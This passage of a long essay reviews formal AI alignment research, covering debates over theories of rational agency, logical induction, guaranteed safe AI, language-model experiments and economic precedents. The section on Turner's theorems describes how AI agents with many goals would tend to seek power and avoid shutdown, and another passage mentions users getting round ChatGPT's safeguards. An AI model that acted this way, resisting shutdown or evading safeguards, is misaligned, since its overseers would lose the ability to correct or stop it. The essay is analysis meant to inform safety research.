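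Four years later, by his own account, Ngo's view had changed dramatically. Altair posted *Agent foundations* in August 2025, and the critic who wanted experiments quoted Ngo's old arguments in support. Within about two months, Ngo commented that he now held something very close to what he had called realism about rationality, although he would have to reread his essay to see exactly how close.

Ngo gave only a brief explanation. He thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also endorsed another commenter's description of a rich field that already includes Turing's work on computation, Gödel's on logic, Pascal's on probability and Darwin's on evolution. Ngo would call this field the study of intelligent agency and add game theory as a central example. When someone asked for a fuller account, he linked to the closest thing he had. He also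 linked to a piece about treating the distinction between alignment and capabilities research as one between science and engineering.

Ngo doesn't answer his earlier argument that brains and neural networks are messy in any of these remarks. The list includes Darwin, even though Ngo had used evolutionary fitness in 2018 as his example of something that resists formalisation. The commenter who wrote the list didn't expect a final theory of agents to appear, and thought the field would keep growing new branches of very different kinds. If Ngo agrees with that too, he may now be closer to Demski than to the realists he described in 2018.

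A commenter in the same discussion raised a third possibility. A theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, as Altair hopes, or it might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers prove some neat results but also have to observe and simulate. For example, biologists first noticed that an animal's energy use rises roughly with the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Others later derived the rule from the way bodies distribute resources. If agents are like this, theorists will need to know which facts to explain before they can find the right mathematics, and Altair's refusal to run experiments will look like a mistake.

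Ngo's change of mind is notable because he knows both sides well, but it doesn't show that a precise theory exists. A theory that predicted the behaviour of real systems would be better evidence, and some researchers have begun to look for such evidence in language models.

### How many levels a theory can support

Shah tried to restate his disagreement with Demski without using the word "real". People make complicated things in layers, and each layer works only if the people using it can mostly ignore the one below. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume the answer will be the sum. In C, the programmer has to remember that very large sums can overflow the space set aside for them, but still doesn't have to think about how the machine adds individual bits.

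In Shah's view, people can build many layers only on top of something that makes extremely accurate predictions. A rough theory can still support conclusions one level up, about things it directly concerns, as the theory of evolution supports the advice about antibiotics. *Something like realism about rationality* breaks his case against MIRI's research into three premises:

- People can rarely use a rough theory to build things two or more levels above it.
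- Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of agents.
- Those theories will always be rough.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an extra level could matter so much. Suppose each result depends on five independent results from the level below, and fails if any of them is wrong.

| Reliability of each basic claim | After one level | After two levels | After three levels |
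|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 88% |
| 99% | 95% | 78% | 28% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.4% | practically 0% |

A claim that is right 80% of the time is good enough for many purposes. But if each result depends on five claims from the level below, a result two levels up depends on 25 of them, and the chance that all 25 are right is about 0.004 (0.8²⁵) if their errors are independent. On these assumptions, even 99% reliability isn't enough for three levels.

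Filan accepted that each extra level adds requirements that could fail, but he thought builders could allow for failure. Computer designers expect some transistors to break, so they build computers that keep working when this happens. Suppose a result needs only three of its five supporting claims to be true. If each claim is 80% reliable, the result is 94% reliable after one level and 99.8% after two, so in this case adding levels makes the result more reliable. To allow for failure in a theory of agents, though, researchers would need to know roughly how often its claims fail and whether they tend to fail together.

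Filan also gave examples of people building successfully on rough theories. Advice based on imperfect theories of management seems to make companies in developing countries more productive, and the founders of the United States designed a government around an incomplete theory of liberty. Shah replied that people in these examples applied the theories directly to the things they were about, so they were building only one level up. He had low confidence in his view about higher levels.

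Demski thought high confidence could instead come from an argument that depends on very few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Computer security experts look for arguments of this kind and don't usually need an exact model of an attacker. An argument with three independent assumptions, each 99% likely, is about 97% reliable, however elaborate the system is. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build. If that system is a neural network and the theory is about ideal agents, it will be hard even to state the right assumptions, let alone be confident in them.

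He also uses the word "level" in two ways. A computer program is built on layers of abstraction. MIRI's theories, however, were supposed to change how researchers do machine learning, which would then produce advanced AI. riceissa calls these steps "levels of indirection", and thinks the same principle applies because each extra step makes it harder for the theory to affect the result. But the penalty could be much smaller: if a theory has to pass through two steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it still has a 64% chance of helping, compared with 0.4% in the table. So Shah's objection is strongest against people who want to build an AI system out of theorems, and weaker against those who hope the theorems will give engineers better ideas.

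Shah is optimistic about some research that is no more exact than MIRI's. He thinks rough concepts can be useful in machine learning safety because they are about existing machine learning systems, so nobody has to build further levels on top of them.

### Knowing how wrong a theory is

Rice and Manheim based their definition of a precise theory on Shah's test of two or more levels. Manheim had objected to this definition when it first appeared in riceissa's post. He argued that moving to a higher level always loses some accuracy, even when the theory below is exact. Physicists can move between quantum theory and Newton's mechanics because they can calculate how much accuracy they lose.

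Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object shows what he means. At ordinary speeds, it gives a value lower than Einstein's by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)², where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For a spacecraft leaving Earth at 11 kilometres a second, that is about one part in a billion. Engineers can use the wrong formula safely because they know how wrong it is and when to stop using it. Shah notes that GPS wouldn't work without relativity.

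This is also why Manheim defended economists' model of the rational agent. Behavioural economics is more realistic, but he thinks nobody can yet calculate how its findings add up across a whole market. The same defence would work for the unrealistic models of agents used in agent foundations if theorists could say how far real systems depart from them.

Mathematical theories of agents can't do this yet. Filan hoped they would come with estimates of their own errors, and Shah agreed that this would make them easier to build on. But Shah expected the estimates to be too wide to be useful. As far as he knew, theories of how deep learning systems generalise had the same problem, except in special cases that don't include deep learning's main successes. So Manheim's objection gives a better test for agent foundations, but it doesn't show that agent foundations can meet it.

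### What each case for HRAD needs

The two questions matter to different degrees for the three cases that make HRAD the most important technical work in alignment.

| Case for HRAD | Does it need a precise theory? | What else has to be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer concepts (deconfusion) | No | Rough understanding helps people align real systems |
| Building an agent from the ground up | Yes | The theory is practical enough to use, or teaches people something about other systems |
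| Predicting any agent | Yes, one that covers every design | Researchers can apply it to opaque systems such as neural networks |

riceissa combines these into a single condition. HRAD deserves priority if

research on making machine learning safe is unpromising, and at least one of these is true:
(a) even a rough theory of rationality helps with alignment;
(b) a precise theory exists, and it helps with alignment;
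(c) a theory that predicts any agent exists.

Ngo's original objection, that no precise theory exists, would defeat (b) and (c) but not (a). Several people at MIRI said they were relying on something close to (a). Demski wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in a true decision theory out there in the world. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people were so confused about agency. Ngo later said he had criticised HRAD more than once before realising that his criticism missed what its researchers cared about. He explained that when a position hasn't been clearly stated, a critic has to work out what it is before arguing against it.

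Shah's argument about levels is broader because it also challenges (a). A rough theory might clear up people's confusion and still be too far from real systems to help them. He made an exception for the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. He said that becoming less confused about this idea is valuable because it is directly about AI safety and therefore only one level away, unlike most of HRAD. *Something like realism about rationality* suggests that Demski would deny that theories of agents must always be rough, while Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that rough theories are so limited. If so, Shah could have convinced one of them without convincing the others.

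People arguing about (b) were also confused about what they wanted the theory for. Yudkowsky once wrote that success in AI would take enough understanding to build a rational agent out of toothpicks and rubber bands. Demski agreed that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but noticed that Ngo could easily have taken such remarks as a promise to predict what any agent would do, which is (c). Demski expected predictions to be much more approximate, since nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn.

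Daniel Dewey, who assessed HRAD as a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised a different problem with (b). He thought even a correct theory might need too much computing power to be usable, and he saw no sign that AIXI had helped anyone build a real system. Soares couldn't tell whether he and Dewey really disagreed or Dewey had misunderstood what MIRI meant by "basic insights". Rice's notes suggest that MIRI might have been content with a theory that works somewhat like probability theory in machine learning, which explains why a method makes sense without specifying the whole system. Kosoy's less demanding plans also don't require a complete specification.

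Few people defended (c). Bensinger thought nobody could achieve it while human-level AI is still new. Wentworth was aiming for it, but he meant something more modest than it sounds. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas behaves without calculating the path of every molecule. Statistical mechanics adds nothing in principle to the underlying laws, but in practice physicists could predict very little without it.

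The participants in these exchanges gave the least attention to the condition about machine learning. Someone could believe in a precise and useful theory of agents and still give it lower priority because they think more direct methods will probably work. Shah said that agreeing with Demski about how exact the theory could be wouldn't change his mind about whether additional MIRI-style work was more valuable than the alternatives.

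Demski was also pessimistic about finding the theory in time to affect real AI systems. He worked as if it were possible because he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it. Shah had much less reason to do so. In his AI Impacts interview, he had estimated a very roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against people, even if those then trying to prevent this did nothing more.

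## What formal work on alignment has delivered so far

Nobody has settled how exact a theory of intelligent agents could be, but formal alignment research now has more than ten years of results to examine. Of the two already discussed, the shutdown-button proofs exposed a fault in a proposed design, and the coherence theorems do not support the conclusion many people drew from them. Other results were more ambitious, and it is easier to say what researchers proved than whether it helped with the original problem.

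### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents MIRI's best-known result on logical uncertainty, the question of how confident to be in unproved mathematical statements.

A sensible person who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. But ordinary probability theory rules out that answer, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

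Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Every day a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner publishes new prices. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, then buy and sell at those prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market.

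Suppose the reasoner keeps charging 30 cents for shares in statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader can sell one share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle the statement, and then sell another. It receives 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it makes an average of 20 cents a share indefinitely. A logical inductor therefore has to lower its price towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits. Other trades are profitable whatever the statements mean. If a statement costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep the 5 cents, because both shares will pay the same.

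Statements about the market itself are harder to price. The statement "my price is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and false otherwise, so everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and finds prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

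The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. No algorithm could have all of them, because some conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of them, which are that a computer can run it and that no fast trader can exploit it. They then proved that it has ten more. For example, a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The fact that so many properties follow from the single criterion of resisting exploitation is a good sign that the criterion is the right one.

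The result answered much of the mathematical question. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a theoretical paper that builds on it, calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues also hoped that the result would eventually help AI scientists obtain guarantees about systems that reason about their own behaviour, but it is still far from doing that. They say that logical inductors are not for practical use and have an "abysmal runtime".

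Another obstacle, besides speed, is that the guarantees concern what happens eventually, and nobody can compute how long that will take. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time. A proof that a machine meets the criterion would therefore give its users no reason to trust it tomorrow.

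Garrabrant and colleagues compare their logical induction algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from 1964, which no computer can run. They note that the basic idea of Solomonoff's method, consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones, is now common in machine learning, and they hoped logical induction would inspire practical methods too. Ten years after their paper, developers still train the most capable AI systems without logical induction.

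### Dewey's assessment of HRAD

In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy estimated a roughly 25% chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI. He also thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising. After allowing for research that others would do anyway, he gave a mature version of HRAD about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI.

Dewey couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought that if HRAD were going to apply to advanced systems, some early results should already apply to existing ones. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers, and Dewey and his colleagues took the reviews as evidence that the work had little potential to reduce the risks. But he knew that experts can overlook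 good work. He believed MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. Programs that run past the end of a text have been a major source of security flaws ever since. Soares feared that AI developers who don't understand reasoning well enough would make similar choices without noticing. The example shows that early choices can matter a great deal, but seeing the flaw in this one didn't require a theory of ideal agents.

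Dewey's doubts about HRAD's applicability seem better supported now than in 2017. Much of his remaining hope for HRAD depended on advanced AI turning out very different from the machine learning of the time. Instead, developers have built the most capable systems by training larger neural networks, which are hard to describe in HRAD's terms. MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, mainly because its leaders don't expect technical work to succeed in time.

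Dewey's preferred alternative has a more mixed record. He wanted developers to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to come from steps that people had endorsed. Language models do learn from human writing and human feedback, which has made them far more cooperative than many people expected. But developers also reward them for reaching correct answers, whether or not a person would approve of each step. If this training produces the dangers that HRAD researchers feared, Dewey will have been too hopeful about how developers would train AI systems, even though he was right about which systems they would build.

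Dewey's 10% estimate is also impossible to score, because it was conditional on HRAD reaching a high level of maturity, which it hasn't. He thought a small programme was worth supporting even at those odds, because few other funders were interested.

### Theorems about seeking power

Alexander Turner's work began much closer to a specific danger, instrumental convergence, in which AI systems with very different goals all seek power. Critics thought people who worried about this were projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting the goals for which seeking power is optimal.

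Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can spend the rest of its time in either the library or the garden. It cares only about the reward it gets in the long run. The table shows every way of assigning rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes.

| Shutdown | Library | Garden | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
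| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six, even though nobody has given the agent a goal of surviving. The general proof starts with any set of rewards that makes shutdown best. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the library makes the library best, so the agent should go right. Each case that favours left is therefore matched by a different case that favours right, so left can't be best in more than half the cases. With 999 places to go instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand.

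Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the average reward that an agent could get from it, across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 1/2, while one that can choose the better of two places can expect 2/3 and so has more power. They prove that in environments with the right kind of symmetry, keeping options open is best for most goals. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of rewarding the player would make it best to avoid being eaten immediately, even ways unrelated to the usual score.

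The theorem is a reply to critics who thought that only human-like instincts could make a machine resist shutdown. But its "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and developers don't pick rewards at random. Someone who wants the agent to shut down can choose one of the first two rows. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking. They also say that trained systems rarely find the best possible course of action, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

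They expected the main conclusions to carry over to trained systems anyway. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner's sequel with Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. It assumes only a decision procedure that people could redirect towards many outcomes by changing its settings. This includes agents that settle for a good enough outcome and some that learn from experience. If most outcomes require staying switched on, most settings will lead the agent to stay switched on. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this result as extending the theory to learned behaviour in the real world.

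By then Turner had begun to doubt the picture of training behind the original theorems. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post explaining them. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model like the fork, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards.) He still considered the post beautiful and technically correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and thought it could harm readers' intuitions, though he said the sequel treated rewards more realistically.

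Turner objected that reward plays a different role in training than in the theorems. Suppose developers reward a language model for polite answers. Each reward adjusts the network to make similar answers more likely. The finished model may be polite without wanting reward or even representing it. If so, researchers can't infer what the model wants from a theorem about agents that maximise reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, from March 2024, Turner wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving the theorems. He estimated that the field had lost tens of thousands of researcher-hours to mistakes like this.

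This is the clearest case of a researcher in the field saying that he spent years proving true theorems about the wrong thing. But Turner attributes the mistake to a widespread, mostly informal belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward, and not to mathematics. The demand for precision may have made matters worse, since it is much easier to prove things about the best possible behaviour than about a trained network. Still, Turner and his co-authors stated the theorems' assumption openly and listed it as a limitation from the start. They knew about the gap but thought it was smaller than Turner now does.

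Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence extend to these theorems. *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges that face many such results, including Turner's. Even so, the theorems could become more relevant if developers increasingly train agents to achieve distant outcomes by whatever means work, because those agents may behave more like the agent at the fork.

### Guaranteed safe AI

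Logical induction and the power-seeking theorems are about idealised agents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes proving that a particular system is safe to use. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers of powerful AI to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and they don't think developers can do so through testing alone.

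OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Better theory has helped make bridges safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate later fell to less than 0.4% a decade.

They also point out that tests can stop being valid when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. Testing is even weaker evidence than they suggest, because a car that fails once every million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. A tester who wanted 95% confidence could claim only that the rate was below about three per million miles.

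A guaranteed safe system, on their definition, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by at most 2 points, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below 4. If a patient's level is 9 and the AI can give at most two units, the lowest possible level is 9 − (2 × 2) = 5, so the verifier can certify that the pump is safe.

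But suppose the patient has been exercising, and each unit lowers their level by 3 points. Two units then bring it down to 3, which is dangerous. The proof is still correct, because it covers only patients who respond as the model says. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to cover every relevant effect and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. A cautious model would assume that each unit lowers every patient's level by 3 points, which would limit the pump to one and two-thirds units. That protects the patient who has been exercising but may leave others with too little insulin. It also works only if the designers thought of exercise or left enough margin to cover it.

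An AI that acts in the wider world would need a far larger model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule against actions that might plausibly harm a human. To check it, the verifier would need formal definitions of harm and causation, as well as predictions of how people will respond to the AI's actions. They accept that this is difficult and suggest using several specifications or world models at once to allow for uncertainty. But if there is a 1% chance that all the models leave out something important, a proof that the risk is one in a million doesn't bring the total risk much below 1%.

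Critics have focused on this gap. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, whereas the threats people care about involve biology, society and other things too complicated to model accurately. He added that using even a perfect model would require good enough measurements of the state of the world. Supporters can reply that engineers face the same difficulty with aircraft and still benefit from calculation. This reply works well for systems with a narrow job, such as the pump, because engineers know roughly what can affect them. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose AI that might persuade people, write software or do scientific research.

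The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British public funder where Dalrymple worked, has backed this approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 suggest that proofs have also become much easier to produce. That helps with the verifier, which was already the best understood of the three parts, but does little for the other two. No developer has released a general-purpose AI model with a guarantee of this kind. For now, guaranteed safe AI is a plausible way to make some specialised systems safer, but it is still only a research proposal for the systems that most worry its proponents.

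### Testing the theories on language models

A more direct way to judge formal theories is to check whether they correctly describe existing AI systems. The commenter who gave the talk in Tokyo complained that theorists had hardly tried their mathematics on capable chatbots, which had been available since 2022. The commenter asked, for example, whether Claude forms the concepts that one theory predicts. Some researchers have tried to answer such questions, mostly with models much smaller than a chatbot.

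In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues tested a theory about what a good predictor must track. Suppose a hidden machine is in state A or state B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who initially thinks the two states equally likely and then sees a 1 should give state A a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. An ideal predictor would update this belief after every symbol.

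Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on symbols from hidden machines like this. The transformers saw only the symbols. In one experiment the machine had three states, so each belief was a set of three probabilities adding up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The theory predicted that the points for all the beliefs would form a fractal. The researchers found this fractal in the networks' activations by fitting a linear map, which is of the same general type as the linear probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders.

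This result is impressive because the theory predicted a strange and specific shape. In another experiment, the networks represented differences between beliefs even when those differences didn't affect the next symbol. But the researchers had designed the hidden machines, so they knew the right beliefs in advance. Nobody knows the hidden machine behind human writing, so the same test is much harder to run on a chatbot.

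Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns what a network learns and when. Dalrymple and colleagues mention Watanabe's work as a step towards knowing when the results of a safety test will still hold in new conditions. Roughly, the theory predicts that learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × error + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the solution's effective complexity. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a better one has an error of 0.49 and a λ of 40. With 10,000 examples, the better solution saves 100 on error but costs 276 more in complexity, so the crude one wins. With 100,000 examples it saves 1,000 and costs only 345 more, so the better one wins. A network might therefore change quite suddenly from one way of solving a problem to another.

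In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes like this by estimating λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the results to divide the training into stages. In the early stages the model learned which words tend to follow each other, and later it developed a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the text. This suggests that λ measures something real. But the theory was originally about an ideal statistical learner, not the step-by-step adjustments that developers use to train networks. Researchers who can describe when a model learns to copy patterns are also still far from being able to warn that it has learned to deceive.

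The question about Claude's concepts refers to Wentworth's work with David Lorell on what they call natural latents. A natural latent is a piece of information that explains everything several observations have in common and that someone could work out from just some of them. If two people each toss the same bent coin a thousand times, the coin's bias is very nearly a natural latent. Someone who knows the bias can learn nothing more about one set of tosses from the other, and either set is enough to estimate the bias. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under certain conditions, two minds that make the same predictions must both have a counterpart of such a concept, even if they think in very different ways.

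If human values depend on concepts like this, an AI might already share those concepts, which would make alignment easier. The theorem can't establish whether human values do depend on them. To find out, researchers would have to choose a concept that matters, such as consent, show that it roughly meets the theorem's conditions, and then find it in several models trained on different data. The coin example is easier because everyone already knows the relevant concept.

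When a critic under Altair's post asked for predictions about real systems, someone working on agent foundations offered another test. Solomonoff's ideal predictor favours short programs, as AIXI does. The commenter had predicted that language models would be fairly good at continuing sequences from random programs without special training, and reported that they were. Peter Bloem had also found that first training a model on a similar task made it better at predicting text. The commenter called this evidence very loose, which seems right. Any good general-purpose pattern-finder would probably do well on sequences from short programs, so the result doesn't show that language models work the way Solomonoff described.

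So the complaint from Tokyo is partly out of date. Formal theories have made some successful predictions about neural networks, and the best of them would have been hard to guess without the mathematics. But these successes concern how networks predict and learn. The questions that led people to agent foundations were mainly about what a system will try to do and whether it will let people correct it, and formal theories have made much less progress on those.

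### How much the record can prove

These four or five research programmes are too small a sample to show that formal work on alignment isn't worthwhile. If only 5% of such programmes ever made a real AI system safer, the chance that four of them would all fail would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the true figure were 25%, which would make formal research very worthwhile, all four would still fail about 32% of the time. Four failures would therefore raise the odds of the 5% figure against the 25% figure by a factor of only about two and a half.

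Turner thinks he misdirected thousands of hours, but nobody knows what he would have done with that time instead. He might have run experiments that turned out to be equally irrelevant, as the DeepMind team's work on sparse autoencoders partly did. He might also have understood the role of reward less well if he hadn't spent years working out what followed from the wrong account of it.

Some of the results may be too recent to judge. Good described the difficulty with logical uncertainty 66 years before Garrabrant and colleagues published their solution, so ten years isn't long to wait for someone to use it. But this is only a partial defence of formal work, because many of the people who do it expect dangerous AI within a decade or two, and a theorem that becomes useful in 2080 would come too late to help.

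The people who know most about each programme also decide what the public hears about it. Garrabrant and colleagues measured their algorithm against a list of 17 properties that they drew up themselves, although they were open about the ones it lacked. Teams will publish a success, such as finding a predicted fractal inside a network, but may not bother to report a failed search for a decision theory in a chatbot. Turner's account is valuable partly because it was embarrassing to give, but he now argues against many of the standard reasons for fearing AI, so he may judge his old work too harshly.

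## What economics, physics and other fields show about formal methods

Alignment research is too young for its history to show much about the effects of rigour, but economists and biologists have argued about exactness for decades. In some cases, we now know what happened to the ideas they set aside because nobody could make them exact.

### Why economists neglect soft topics

In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), George Akerlof argues that economics rewards "hard" research, such as mathematical models and careful statistics, over "soft" research, which relies on looser evidence. He says this leads economists to commit "sins of omission" by ignoring important topics that they can't study in a hard way.

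Akerlof builds on a theory by Glenn Ellison, who described academic papers by two qualities and explained how a profession can come to care too much about one of them. Akerlof uses hardness and importance as the two qualities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that journals score each topic out of 10 for both, take a weighted average, and publish papers on any topic that averages above 6.

| Topic | Importance | Hardness | Score if hardness counts for 30% | Score if hardness counts for 70% |
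|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important but soft | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Minor but hard | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Fairly good on both | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Changing the weights swaps the first two topics, but journals publish the third either way. An editor could therefore see many good papers and never notice a problem.

Akerlof gives three reasons for economists' preference for hardness. Economists are proud of being more rigorous than other social scientists, they want to look clever when they come up for promotion, and the profession attracts people who already like hardness too much. adamShimi made a similar complaint about the newcomers whom MIRI's formal work attracted.

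One reader of the paper asked why an editor would choose a hard, minor article when everyone likes importance. The likely reason is that referees can agree much more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether its subject matters. Akerlof's slides for an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission* (2017), support this. In them, he blames a narrow idea of scientific method (simple models and statistical analysis) for drawing economists to problems that are easy to pursue. His criticism covers statistics as well as mathematics, so he is closer to Wentworth, who blames ease of checking, than to people who object only to theorems.

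The slides give motivation as an example. Economists usually assume that people maximise profit or some other fixed quantity, whereas Akerlof thinks people act on the stories they are telling themselves at the time, which are much more varied and harder to model. Another of his examples, the financial crisis of 2008, which few economists foresaw, is open to dispute. In Project Syndicate's *Why Did Economists Not Foresee the Crisis?*, Raghuram Rajan rejects the explanation that economists lacked suitable models. He puts more of the blame on specialisation, which left few people able to combine what different experts knew.

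It is hard to measure how much economists have missed, because nobody can count the papers that were never written. URPE, an association of radical economists, quotes Akerlof's worry about "the analysis that is never seen, that never becomes a paper". The closest thing to evidence is *What's Worth Knowing* (2025), Peter Andre and Armin Falk's survey of almost 10,000 economists. Most respondents were dissatisfied with the topics and aims of economic research, and on average they wanted it to be riskier and more relevant to policy. This suggests that economists are following incentives that few of them like. But respondents disagreed widely about what to study instead, so the survey doesn't show which topics are right. Andre and Falk cite Max Weber's argument that science can't determine what is worth knowing.

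### How development economics lost an idea and recovered it

Paul Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes an omission that economists later repaired. In the 1940s and 1950s, several economists thought poor countries could get stuck in poverty because a modern factory is profitable only if other industries modernise too. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined 20,000 workers leaving the land for a new shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money by itself, but if many industries built factories at once, their workers would be customers for all of them.

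The argument depends on economies of scale, which let a large factory make each shoe more cheaply than a small one can. They tend to produce a few big firms that can influence prices, and until about 1975 economists had no general way to model an economy like that. Krugman says a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's would have been unpublishable after 1970, if not earlier. Nobody had refuted the theory, but by the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, it seemed meaningless.

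In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found a simple way to model it. To see how Krugman's version works, suppose 100 workers are available for each product. With traditional methods, each worker makes one unit, which sells for one traditional wage. A modern factory needs 30 workers to operate at all, plus half a worker for each unit it makes, and it has to pay 1.3 times the traditional wage. It can't charge more than the traditional price, because traditional producers would undercut it.

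| | Units sold | Workers needed | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factory modernises alone | 100 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 104 | −4 |
| Every industry modernises | 140 | 30 + 70 = 100 | 130 | 10 |

A country can fail to industrialise because no factory owner wants to modernise first, even though all of them could profit by modernising together. In one economic model, this trap exists only if modern wages are between 1.25 and 1.4 times traditional wages. Below that range, a lone factory would make money, so the country would industrialise without help. Above it, modernising would lose money even if everyone did it. Krugman thinks verbal accounts had made the trap sound inevitable, whereas in the model it is only a possibility, which economists can check by measuring wages and costs.

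This history gives critics of precision a lot of support, including a kind of comparison they lack in alignment. Arthur Lewis's theory of development came from the same field and period as the neglected idea, but it left out economies of scale, so economists could model it with the tools they had. They wrote a great many papers about it, even though Krugman considers its evidence weak and the neglected idea more interesting. He adds that the view of the economy that economists could model eventually shaped much real policy through the World Bank and other institutions.

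He compares this to the history of European maps of Africa. In the 15th century, mapmakers relied on travellers' tales, so they filled the interior with real places such as Timbuktu and with men who had mouths in their stomachs. Later they accepted only reports from reliable people with sextants and compasses. The coastlines became accurate, but the interior went blank for a time. By the end of the 19th century, the stricter methods had produced much better maps of the whole continent.

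Defenders of precision can point to that ending. Albert Hirschman and Gunnar Myrdal, two leading development theorists, gave up trying to formalise their ideas and made a principle of it. Krugman admires Hirschman's book but thinks it led his followers into a dead end. Economists took up the theory again only after someone had modelled it. The model produces the trap without culture, ignorance or irrational investors, which many people had thought it must involve. It also showed that many economists were wrong to dismiss the trap as nonsense on the grounds that sensible firms would simply adopt a better technology.

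Krugman has a stake in this argument, because he won the 2008 Nobel Prize for work that helped supply formal models of the growth of cities. The prize committee's background paper gives an account similar to his, in which writers in the 1950s understood the importance of economies of scale to that growth but had no well-articulated models. His claim that ideas lose their influence unless someone models them also partly reflects which kinds of argument economists accept.

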